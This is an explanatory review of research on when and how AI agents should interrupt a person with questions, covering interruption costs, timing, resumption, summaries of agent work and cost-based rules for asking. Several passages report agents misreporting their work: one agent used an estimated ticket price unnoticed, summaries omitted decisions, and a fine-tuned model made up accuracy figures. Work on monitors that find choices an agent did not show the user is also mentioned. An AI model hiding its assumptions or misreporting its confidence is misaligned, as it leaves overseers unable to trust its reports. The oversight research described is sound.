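*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, describes a laboratory experiment in which 48 students answered a set of work emails, some with interruptions by phone or chat and some without. Students finished sooner when they were interrupted, and the researchers found no difference in quality, but the students reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people make up for interruptions by working faster, which puts them under more strain. Writers often cite this paper for the claim that people take 23 minutes to return to interrupted work, but the experiment did not produce that figure.

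Monk and colleagues mention other exceptions. In a 1999 experiment by Speier, Valacich and Vessey, interruptions helped people make simple decisions and hindered them on complex ones. Altmann and colleagues cite work by Ariga and Lleras (2011), which found that a brief break can prevent attention from declining during long, monotonous tasks. An agent's question might help the writer if it arrived during an hour of dull data entry.

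Hirsch and colleagues found that interruptions slowed people down but did not reliably cause more errors. They suggest that a sequence of three or four steps may be too short to get lost in. That would explain why their results differ from those for UNRAVEL, which has seven steps, and WORTKLAU, which has eight.

### What carries over to a person interrupted by an agent

None of these experiments involved an agent. The participants were mostly students doing arbitrary tasks, and the interruption usually immediately replaced their work on the screen. The writer can finish her sentence before she looks at the question, and her document still shows what she has written. Both should make it easier for her to resume.

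The document does not always show her progress, though. If she is checking eight quarterly totals against the original records, the page doesn't show which ones she has checked, so even a question that takes her only a few seconds could plausibly make her lose her place. This is less likely when she is correcting spelling, because each correction is visible and the order doesn't matter.

The difficulty of the agent's question probably matters more to her recovery than a small change in its length. Monk's formula implies that cutting her answering time from 90 seconds to 60 would shorten her resumption lag by less than a tenth of a second. While she looks up the finance department's quarters and weighs two options, she has less attention left for remembering the sentence she was about to write. The question is also about the same sales figures as her report. These experiments don't show whether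 that similarity would keep her goals active or make her confuse the two tasks.

Frequent approval prompts could slow a person down even between prompts. In Radović's experiment, people interrupted more than 200 times in a session of about 90 minutes slowed down between interruptions, but those interrupted 72 times did not. An agent that asks a question twice an hour is unlikely to have the same effect.

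She could lose the most time if she doesn't go straight back to her report. After answering, she may read through the agent's spreadsheet and then check her email, much as the people at Microsoft drifted from one program to another. Some of that time could be useful, since she might notice in the spreadsheet that the agent is counting online orders. A reasonable estimate of the time she loses to one question therefore starts with the time she needs to answer it, plus some seconds to resume. It should include minutes of further delay only if she is likely to drift, and should leave out any of that time she would spend usefully.

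## Are some moments better than others for interrupting a person?

How disruptive a question is also depends on when it arrives. People usually mind an interruption less just after finishing a step than in the middle of one, and in two experiments they got back to work about five seconds sooner. Better timing has not reliably shortened whole tasks, and only one of the experiments below found fewer errors. Tests of AI assistants for programmers also suggest that timing matters, but they changed what the assistant offered as well as when.

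### Why a boundary should help

In 1986 Miyata and Norman suggested that a person's mental load falls briefly at a task boundary. Finishing a task frees the attention and memory it needed, and a message that arrives before the next task begins has less to compete with. Memory for goals predicts the same thing, because a person between tasks has fewer half-finished intentions to keep active.

Most work consists of large steps made up of smaller ones. Psychologists call the boundaries between large steps coarse and the boundaries between small steps fine. When the writer finishes her section on spring sales, she reaches a coarse boundary. The end of each sentence in that section is a fine one. At the end of a sentence she still has to remember where the paragraph is going and which figures she meant to cite next, while at the end of the section she can forget most of that. If the hypothesis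 is right, the end of a section is a better moment to interrupt her than the end of a sentence, and either is better than the middle of a sentence.

### Annoyance without delay

To test this, researchers need a way to locate the boundaries without relying on their own judgement. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed 25 people screen recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note the coarse and fine steps. The researchers predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be between two steps that most viewers had noted, and the worst would be in the middle of a step that few had noted.

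Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for a publication. They did each kind of task once without interruption and once each with an interruption at the best, the worst and a random moment. Each interruption filled the screen with a news story, and the student had to choose a headline for it before going on. In the document task, the best moment came just after a correction, and the worst came while the student was typing, selecting or confirming one.

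Students rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. They also judged the well-timed program more respectful of their work. The paper's introduction describes the first result as a 56% reduction in annoyance, but annoyance was only 36% lower at the best moments than at the worst.

An agent that ignores timing will interrupt at random moments, not always at the worst ones. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with 16 students that difference was not statistically reliable. The video task may also have exaggerated the effect of timing, because the news story appeared on top of the clip the students were meant to watch.

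Timing had no reliable effect on the resumption lag or on the time students spent on the task. The researchers measured the lag only to the nearest second, and only until the student brought the work window back to the front. A student could click on the window well before remembering what to do in it.

### Five seconds in two other experiments

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, measured how long people took after an interruption to make their first action that advanced the task. They chose when to interrupt based on pupil size, which increases with mental load. They had previously recorded it with a head-mounted eye tracker to find the boundaries between parts of each task where the load was lowest and highest.

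Their 12 participants took 2.1 seconds to resume when interrupted at a low-load boundary, 6.7 seconds at a high-load boundary and 5.7 seconds at a random moment. They were also least annoyed at the low-load boundaries, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Powers (2019) found a similar gap in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, the thesis behind a 2023 article by Powers and Scerbo. Her 54 students planned a weekend in Chicago by comparing rental cars, attractions and restaurants. Pop-ups showed them trip-related offers that they had to read but didn't have to answer. Pop-ups at a coarse boundary appeared after the student had written down the details of one option and before they opened the next. Those at a fine boundary appeared when the student had found a price but not yet written it down.

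Students took 3.2 seconds to resume when pop-ups came at coarse boundaries and 8.6 seconds when they came at fine ones. They also reported a higher mental workload at fine boundaries. Frustration and errors did not differ reliably between the two.

Completion time did not either, but Powers had subtracted the resumption lag from it, so the measure left out the delay she had found. Including the lag would probably not have changed the result, because three delays of about five seconds are hard to detect in an 11-minute task when individual times typically vary by three minutes or more.

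In Iqbal and Bailey's experiment, the bad moments came when people had recalled a figure but not entered it, or had placed the cursor but not typed the change. In Powers's, they came when people had a price only in mind. Much of the disruption may therefore come from interrupting people before they have recorded the information they're holding in mind. If the writer has just read a total in one window and is about to type it in another, it is a bad time to ask her about quarters, even though she is between two steps.

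### Between tasks or during them

*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) compared interruptions during a task with interruptions after it. Fifty people did 18 short main tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers or filling in a form, and 12 interrupting tasks, such as choosing a headline or deciding whether to sell shares. Half of the people received the interrupting tasks midway through main tasks, and the other half received them between main tasks. Both groups had the same amount of work.

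The group interrupted mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in the other group. They also rated the interruptions as more annoying (11.4 versus 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 25), and their anxiety rose almost twice as much over the session.

However, they made just as many errors on the tasks that nobody interrupted, so interruptions can't have caused those errors by making people lose their place. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people kept some attention in reserve because they expected an interruption at any moment. If so, one well-timed question would not help the writer much. She would have to learn from experience that the agent never asks in the middle of something.

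People who were interrupted during tasks took 3% to 27% longer on the interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this as the difference between interrupting people during tasks and interrupting them between tasks. Those two groups did not differ reliably in the time they spent on the main tasks, perhaps because individuals vary so much in speed.

People also finished the interrupting tasks about 15% faster when interrupted midway through other work, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers think people were hurrying to get back to that work. The interrupting tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether haste made the answers worse. Worse answers would matter more when an agent interrupts, because it will act on whatever the writer tells it.

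Even between tasks, interruptions annoyed people more after harder work. One participant said that the harder the task had been, "the more I wanted a break before performing a peripheral task". Mental load may take a while to fall, so right after the writer finishes a hard section may not be the best time for a question.

### When a larger boundary is no better

In these experiments, the bad moments fell inside a step or between two closely linked actions. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, asked whether interrupting between groups of steps is better than interrupting between steps within a group. They had 48 students make six judgements about digits in a fixed order, in two groups of three. Sometimes a letter task interrupted them for 2 or 4 seconds before the second, third or fourth judgement. The fourth judgement began the second group,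 so the researchers expected an interruption there to do the least harm.

Among the 42 students whose data could be analysed, an interruption slowed the next judgement by 485 milliseconds when it came before the second judgement, 639 before the third and 515 before the fourth. The students seemed to think of the sequence as two groups, with the second starting at the fourth judgement, because they slowed down there even without interruptions. Interrupting between the groups was better than interrupting before the last step of a group, but no better than interrupting after the first step.

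Hirsch and colleagues suggest that how disruptive an interruption is depends on how much the person has to reconstruct afterwards. Before the second judgement, a student has to recall one finished step, and before the third, two. Before the fourth, the student only has to know that the first group is done. If the writer is checking eight quarterly totals, one year at a time, a question after the first quarter or after the whole first year should disrupt her less than one after the third quarter.

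Students picked the wrong step 7.3% of the time after an interruption, compared with 1.5% otherwise, but neither the timing nor the length of the interruption reliably changed the error rate. The researchers recruited only enough people to detect large effects, so they could have missed a small difference between 2 and 4 seconds.

The five experiments agree better on speed and annoyance than on errors:

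| Study | Better moment | Worse moment | Time to resume | Annoyance or frustration | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczyk and Bailey | Between two clear steps | During a step | No reliable difference | Lower at the better moment | Not measured |
| Iqbal and Bailey | Boundary with low load | Boundary with high load | 2.1 s vs 6.7 s | Lower, but not reliably | Not measured |
| Bailey and Konstan | Between tasks | Halfway through a task | Not measured | Lower at the better moment | Half as many |
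| Powers | After recording an option | Before recording a price | 3.2 s vs 8.6 s | No reliable difference in frustration | No reliable difference |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Between groups of steps | Before the last step of a group | 0.52 s vs 0.64 s of extra time | Not measured | No reliable difference |

### Can software find the right moment?

In three of these experiments, by Adamczyk and Bailey, Iqbal and Bailey, and Powers, an experimenter watched the participant and triggered the interruption by hand. Software that makes more mistakes than the experimenters in choosing when to interrupt will achieve less.

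One method is to model the task in advance. Powers divided each part of the trip planning into the smallest steps she could. A program with such a list could wait to interrupt until the person completes a step. This suits work that follows a fixed procedure, such as filling in a form, better than it suits writing, because a writer may jump between sections or delete a paragraph she has just finished.

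Researchers can estimate mental load from pupil size without a list of the task's steps, but they need an eye tracker. Iqbal and Bailey proposed that researchers with the equipment measure mental load during common tasks once and share the resulting models. Like any other task model, these would require a list of steps.

Activity logs are easier to collect. In a 2007 study, Iqbal and Bailey had observers watch recordings of people at work and label the boundaries, then built statistical models to predict those labels from logged events. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, reports that 69% to 87% of the predicted boundaries were correct, depending on the type of boundary. Those percentages don't measure how many boundaries the models missed, and each miss would further delay a waiting question. The survey also describes an attempt to use the structure of a task to predict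 how disruptive an interruption would be. Those predictions were 56% to 77% accurate.

The labels are partly a matter of opinion. The people who watched Adamczyk and Bailey's recordings agreed only 60% to 80% of the time about where the steps were.

Recent assistants rely on similar signals. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) notes that writing assistants often time their help by events that software can observe, and adds more specific conditions based on the writing. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions while a programmer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a deployed system that also adjusts its timing based on how developers respond.

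Signs of strain can also be a reason to interrupt. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) measures people's skin conductance to detect overload early, so that an AI model can offer help as soon as they begin to struggle. An agent with a question is asking for help rather than offering it, so if it used this detector, it would need to wait until the strain had passed.

### Assistants that wait for a programmer's break

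In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students program with an assistant that could start a conversation after certain events, such as when a student ran the program or stopped typing for 30 seconds. Of its 398 interventions, the students took up 53%, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive.

Students took up 73% of the interventions that came after they pasted several lines and 67% of those that came after they ran the program. Both events mark a boundary in the work. Finishing a block of code, such as a loop, also marks a boundary, but students ignored about half of the interventions that came then. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else, so students may have ignored them because of their content rather than their timing.

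The 30-second pause was meant to catch moments of low mental load, but participants said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing. If the writer stares at a half-finished paragraph for a minute, software that tracks only her keyboard could easily treat this as a break.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested the idea in ordinary work. For five days, professional developers used an assistant that offered to improve their code at three kinds of moment:

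| When the assistant made its offer | Offers | Accepted | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit, which saves a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
| After the developer gave the AI an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

"Accepted" here means only that the developer opened the suggestions. Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers are most receptive at boundaries in their work. That is likely, but the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the new code. After a developer rejected an edit, it offered more help, which one developer compared to advertising. Developers might have dismissed that second offer regardless of when it came.

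The ambiguous requests most closely match an agent's question about quarters. Developers accepted almost as many offers after these requests as after commits, and the difference could easily be chance because only 35 offers followed ambiguous requests. The developers had just asked the AI for something, so a message about that request was at least relevant to what they were doing.

The developers also took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, compared with 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues attribute this difference partly to good timing. But the assistant's unprompted suggestions were more often changes that a developer could apply at once, while developers who asked for help more often received example code to study.

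Neither study isolated the effect of timing, because neither sent the same message both at a boundary and at a random moment. Frequency probably matters too. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a programming assistant that chose when to step in made people more productive than one that waited for requests, but participants preferred it only when it stepped in rarely and at intervals.

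### How long is it worth waiting?

Saving five seconds is a modest gain when the question takes the writer 90 seconds to answer. The reduction in annoyance may matter more, since it could decide whether she keeps letting the agent ask. None of these experiments measured whether people who reach a boundary are more or less likely to turn to their email afterwards, a distraction that could take her far more than five seconds.

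Good moments to interrupt were also never far away in the experiments. Bailey and Konstan's tasks lasted about 30 seconds each. Powers's students reached a coarse boundary roughly every three minutes. In Adamczyk and Bailey's document task, the best moment came after a single correction. Iqbal and Bailey found that their best moments were on average only a few seconds from the others.

This is good evidence for letting the writer finish her sentence, or type in the number she has just looked up, before showing her the question. It doesn't show that holding the question for half an hour, until she finishes the section, would help her any more, and the agent would have to go without an answer during that time.

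## What helps a person resume work, both their own and the agent's?

People resume their own work faster if they have a few seconds to prepare for an interruption and then find the screen as they left it. The agent's task is harder to pick up because the agent may have kept working in the meantime. Summaries and dashboards help people catch up, and people who use them feel better informed. In a controlled comparison, though, people with a better summary missed as many of the agent's mistakes as the others did.

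### A few seconds' warning

In *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted 19 students who were moving coloured discs between pegs to match a pattern. After the third of six moves, a true-or-false reasoning question sometimes replaced the puzzle. The question appeared either immediately or after a three-second pause, during which the students could see the discs but not move them.

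Students took 2.31 seconds to make the fourth move when nothing interrupted them, 6.05 seconds after a sudden interruption, and 3.77 seconds after an interruption preceded by a three-second pause. The pause removed about 60% of the delay, but it lasted longer than the 2.3 seconds it saved. A warning is therefore more useful if the person can keep working during it, as the writer can when she finishes her sentence before opening the agent's question.

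Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) proposed that people use the interruption lag to prepare for their return. In the memory-for-goals theory, preparation can help in two ways. Thinking about the next step makes that goal more active just before it starts to fade. The person can also link the goal to something on the screen, so that seeing it again brings the goal to mind. The link works only if this cue is there both when they stop and when they return.

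Later experiments support the second part. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006), people resumed a puzzle more slowly if the researchers had rearranged the colours of its discs during the interruption, even though the same moves still solved it. *Reminders, Alerts and Pop-ups* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2007) also reports that people resumed faster when the interrupting task appeared in a corner of the screen than when it covered the puzzle.

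More complicated work may need a longer warning. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) had 96 students allocate fuel and ammunition to simulated tanks. An icon warned them two, four, six or eight seconds before an interruption. Half could still see the tank task during the warning, and the others saw a blank screen. Seeing the task reliably shortened the time students took to resume it only with the eight-second warning. Even then, the difference seemed to arise because the blank-screen group got slower, so the experiment doesn't establish that eight seconds is better than two.

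Letting people answer a notification whenever they like doesn't guarantee that they will prepare before switching. In a second experiment, Hodgetts and Jones let 27 students choose when to switch to the reasoning question, and they resumed no faster than after sudden interruptions. About half the time they switched immediately, after 1.5 seconds on average. The writer may do the same if she wants to deal with the agent's question quickly.

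### Leaving a marker

Cues can also help when the person returns. *Interruptions, visual cues, and the microstructure of interaction* (Weng, Huber and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment in which people resumed faster when a red arrow appeared beside their last action than when they had a subtle cue or no cue. It also mentions intensive-care nurses who kept hold of an object from the interrupted task as a reminder.

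Making notes under time pressure can slow a person's return to a task. In *Managing Multiple Tasks*, Clifford and Altmann (2004) gave 48 students a six-second warning before an interruption. Those who could still see their task resumed faster, but those who had to fill in a paper form about it during the warning resumed more slowly. The form may have taken up the time they needed to think about their next step.

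A better marker for the writer would be part of the work itself. If she ticks each quarterly total as she checks it, the page will show where she stopped, and she won't have to write anything extra when a question arrives. These experiments didn't test ticks, but ticks should work much like the arrow.

### When the agent's task has moved on

Unlike the writer's own report, the agent's analysis keeps changing while she is away from it. A theory called threaded cognition predicts that people can't rely on their memory of a task that keeps changing and have to work out its current state from what they now see.

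Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, had 110 people track five red dots among seven black ones as all of them drifted across a screen. Sometimes arithmetic problems hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving. When the dots reappeared, all 12 were black and still, and people had to pick out the five that had been red. After 30-second interruptions, they found 2.53 on average, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing.

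The researchers also measured each person's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, and how quickly they could find a letter among similar ones. People with better working memory were more accurate after interruptions of every length, so memory stayed useful even as the scene changed. People who searched faster resumed faster after the two longer interruptions, of 15 and 30 seconds, but they were no more accurate. Neither ability mattered much, and together they explained only about 6% of the variation in how quickly people resumed after those longer interruptions.

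The dots moved slowly, so their old positions were still a rough guide, but an agent can change far more in an hour. The writer will probably still remember what she asked for and why, which she needs to judge the work. Her memory of the work's progress will be out of date, and she might assume the shared spreadsheet is still empty when her colleague is already using it. The most useful thing to show her is what has changed since she last looked.

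An agent leaves a record of what it did, but people can find that record hard to use. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts a web page by price and filters it by location. Someone who follows the link in the agent's summary may see the page without those settings and have to recreate them to check the answer.

### Do summaries help people find mistakes?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses websites. In the first, 12 people each ran three tasks at once. They liked having summaries and screenshots when they returned to a task, but found the log long and repetitive. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find a child's ticket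 price and used an estimate instead. Only three of those six participants noticed.

For the final study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Each item linked to the evidence in the log. Another 12 people used either this display or the ordinary log to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct:

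| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them, and they felt more confident when they missed one. The ticks beside the requirements may partly explain this, because the display showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

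A person supervising several agents also has to notice which one needs help. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a tool that planned the work, logged each agent's session and showed all the agents on a dashboard. With the tool, the developers completed an average of 5.7 of six coding tasks, compared with 4.2 without it. They rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 out of 7 with the tool, compared with 3.6 without it.

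Participants' ratings of control, trust and success in redirecting agents did not reliably improve. Some said that checking each session themselves had helped them remember what the agents were doing. One described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". The plan may have contributed as much as the dashboard to the extra completed tasks, because it warned developers when two tasks would change the same file.

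Another approach is to show people the agent's decisions while it works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the person's request left open, such as how to calculate a quantity. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions without interrupting the agent. Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar to make short videos or small web programs. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

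Sidecar suits someone who would otherwise sit and wait. Those waits typically lasted little more than a minute. The writer has a report to work on, so she may be better off seeing the list of decisions when she comes back. Neither Pu's group nor Long's tested what people knew about the agents' work. Both relied on ratings, and the aquarium researchers' results show how much confidence can differ from accuracy.

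A summary also can't help with a decision it leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) therefore examines what agents' summaries contain, regardless of how readers use them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent did not show the user and point to the evidence for them. Such software could check the agent's account of its work.

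### What an agent's question should contain

An escalation has to bring the writer up to date on the agent's task without taking too much of her attention from her own. A poor message about the quarters would be:

> I've found an ambiguity in the dates. How would you like me to proceed?

She would have to open the log to learn which dates the agent means, what the choices are and whether they matter. This message does that work for her:

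> Should "first quarter" mean January to March or February to April? I recommend February to April, because the company's financial year starts in February. I have cleaned two years of sales data, including online orders. I have not calculated any totals or changed the shared spreadsheet. Your answer affects every quarterly total and chart. I can keep working without it until 11:00. If I haven't heard from you by then, I'll prepare both versions in a separate file and leave the shared spreadsheet alone.

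The first sentence states the decision she has to make. The facts that follow save her from looking up the financial year, which should also help her return to her report. Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed their task more slowly after one hard sum than after four easy ones, so it makes sense to leave her as little as possible to work out.

The agent's account of its work might also help her catch a mistake that the agent had no reason to ask about. When she reads "including online orders", she may realize that she wanted only sales in shops. So the agent should list its main assumptions as well as the steps it has completed.

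The agent's recommendation saves the person effort but could sway her, as the agent's preferences swayed the professional analysts in Anthropic's experiment. So the message should name the alternative and give a reason she can check. She should also be able to answer in her own words, since both options may be wrong.

She will use the deadline to judge how long she can put the question off, so it should be the time when the agent runs out of other useful work. Anything the agent does after that should be easy to undo. For example, it could prepare both versions in a separate file, which takes some computing time, rather than put a guess in the shared spreadsheet, which could mislead her colleague.

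None of these studies compared one wording of an agent's question with another, so most of this advice is inferred:

| Part of the message | Support for including it |
|---|---|
| The decision needed | Inferred from experiments on difficult interruptions |
| The options and a recommendation | Some people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted choices beyond accepting or rejecting an action; the effect of a recommendation in a question is untested |
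| What the agent has done and assumed | Tested in summaries of finished work: people found errors faster but no more often |
| What depends on the answer | Inferred |
| What happens without an answer, and when | Inferred |

*Handoff Debt* (2026) tests structured notes about interrupted coding tasks, but the notes are read by another agent that takes over the work. That agent has no other work to lose its place in, so a format that suits it may be too long for a person who is in the middle of writing a report.

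## When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent should ask a question when the chance that its best guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss the answer would prevent, exceeds the loss caused by interrupting. Agents often misjudge that chance or fail to notice that they are guessing. In a test from April 2026, leading models missed 39% to 86% of the gaps in their instructions, and 44% to 74% of the questions they asked were unnecessary. Newer models solve far more of the same tasks, but in another recent test, most of their questions still had nothing to do with what the person had left out.

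### The basic rule

Suppose the sales agent believes the writer means financial quarters, with a 20% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, she will need 60 minutes to have the charts redone and rewrite the paragraphs based on them. Asking her takes 8 minutes of her time. She needs about two to answer and get back to her sentence, and the other six allow for the chance that she drifts off to her email. These numbers are illustrative.

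If the agent guesses, the expected loss is 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes. That is more than 8, so it should ask, which saves her four minutes on average. In symbols, the agent should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the best guess is wrong, L is the loss the answer would prevent and c is the cost of asking. The break-even chance is c/L, here 8/60, or about 13%. If she never drifted and a question cost her only two minutes, it would fall to about 3%.

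Equivalently, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − c/L, which is about 87% in the example. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate.

In terms of value of information, a question is worth nothing if the answer would not change what the agent does, however unsure the agent is. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but wouldn't help the agent choose.

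The agent may also be able to do better than guess, by preparing both sets of totals and letting the writer pick one at the end. If picking takes her five minutes, asking now can save only that much, so the question is no longer worth an eight-minute interruption.

Instead of asking, an agent could look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records before it asks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that last year's reports show which quarters the company uses, and that a search finds this information half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the information is less likely to be there, so a second search has a 21% chance and, if that fails too, a third has a 14% chance. At some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

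### What the rule needs

The agent needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If it estimates 10% when the true chance is 20%, it will calculate an expected loss of six minutes and decide to guess, which will take four more minutes of the writer's time on average than asking would have.

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Calibration is necessary for deciding when to ask a question, but it isn't enough. An agent that is right on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which tasks need a question. According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, but their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they won't has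 not improved consistently.

The rule also assumes that the person answers correctly. If the writer would answer wrongly 5% of the time and the agent would follow her answer, the question prevents (0.20 − 0.05) × 60 = 9 minutes of loss, barely more than the time it takes up. If she would be wrong 10% of the time, it prevents only 6 minutes of loss, so the agent should guess.

People's replies can also leave out what the agent needs. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), 19 people worked with agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, people omitted the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while a language model playing the user omitted it in 7%. Most of the tests below use a language model as the user, so they may overstate how much an agent gains by asking.

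Assuming that every question takes the same amount of the writer's time is another simplification. In Radović's experiment, very frequent interruptions slowed people down even between interruptions. If the agent's first question of the afternoon takes eight minutes of her time and each later one takes five minutes more than the one before, the second takes 13. An expected loss of 12 minutes from not asking would then justify the first question but not the second.

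When several agents share one person, a question from one agent also delays the others. Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time she spends answering, and for each period that a task remains unfinished. They prove that the best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so it can't be found by scoring each one on its own. In 864 simulated cases, their method of estimating how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average total penalty 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. The method needs estimates of how likely each search is to succeed, which a real agent may not have.

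Some losses can't be measured in minutes. If the wrong totals reach the finance department's budget, a colleague who had no say in taking the risk has to deal with the consequences. A company might also reasonably refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 8,000 minutes, even though the expected loss is the same as from asking one question, especially if nobody could undo the action. L also changes during the task, since an answer that comes after the agent has drawn the charts can't save the time spent drawing them.

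Most importantly, the agent has to notice there is something to ask, and the rule would not have helped with the writer's slip about "all sales".

### Models have very different thresholds

DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight models need to be before they act. The models predicted whether people would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. After each prediction, the model had to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt usually included an accuracy figure, for example that a simple rule had been right for 91% of similar applicants.

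All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but at very different levels. The researchers defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Each threshold corresponds to a ratio between the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of asking |
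| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

In the writer's example, a mistake loses her 7.5 times as much time as a question. GPT-5-mini would usually guess even when it was only 60% sure, and each such guess would lose her an average of 24 minutes. GPT-5-nano would ask about as often as it should for her, but far too often if mistakes lost her little time. Model size doesn't reliably predict caution, since the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen family but less cautious in the GPT-5 family.

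The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 66% of model-condition combinations. GPT-5-mini's average confidence (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%), but only because its over- and underconfidence cancelled out. Its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on comments.

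They then tried to correct the thresholds, using a mistake that costs four times as much as asking. The right policy is to escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. These are the shares of decisions that followed it:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62% | 65% |
| With the costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| With more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| With both | 79% | 87% |

Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The model then made the right decision almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training.

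However, the score fell to about 84% on hotels and loans without the accuracy figure, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as asking. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. It had learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. Real agents are seldom told how likely they are to be right.

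These were yes-or-no predictions with fixed penalties, and the models are small or no longer current, so their exact thresholds are of limited use today. The variation among them is still a good reason to measure a new model's threshold before relying on it.

### Calculating the value of each question

The models in that study only had to decide whether to escalate, but an agent with a real task also has to choose what to ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates the value of each candidate question while the agent works. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is, updates the probabilities as if it had received that answer, and works out how good its best action would then be. It averages these values, weighted by the likelihood of each answer, then subtracts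 the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and repeats the process after each answer.

They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from doctor-patient chats, choosing a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With the same penalty per question, the method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped, because a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes.

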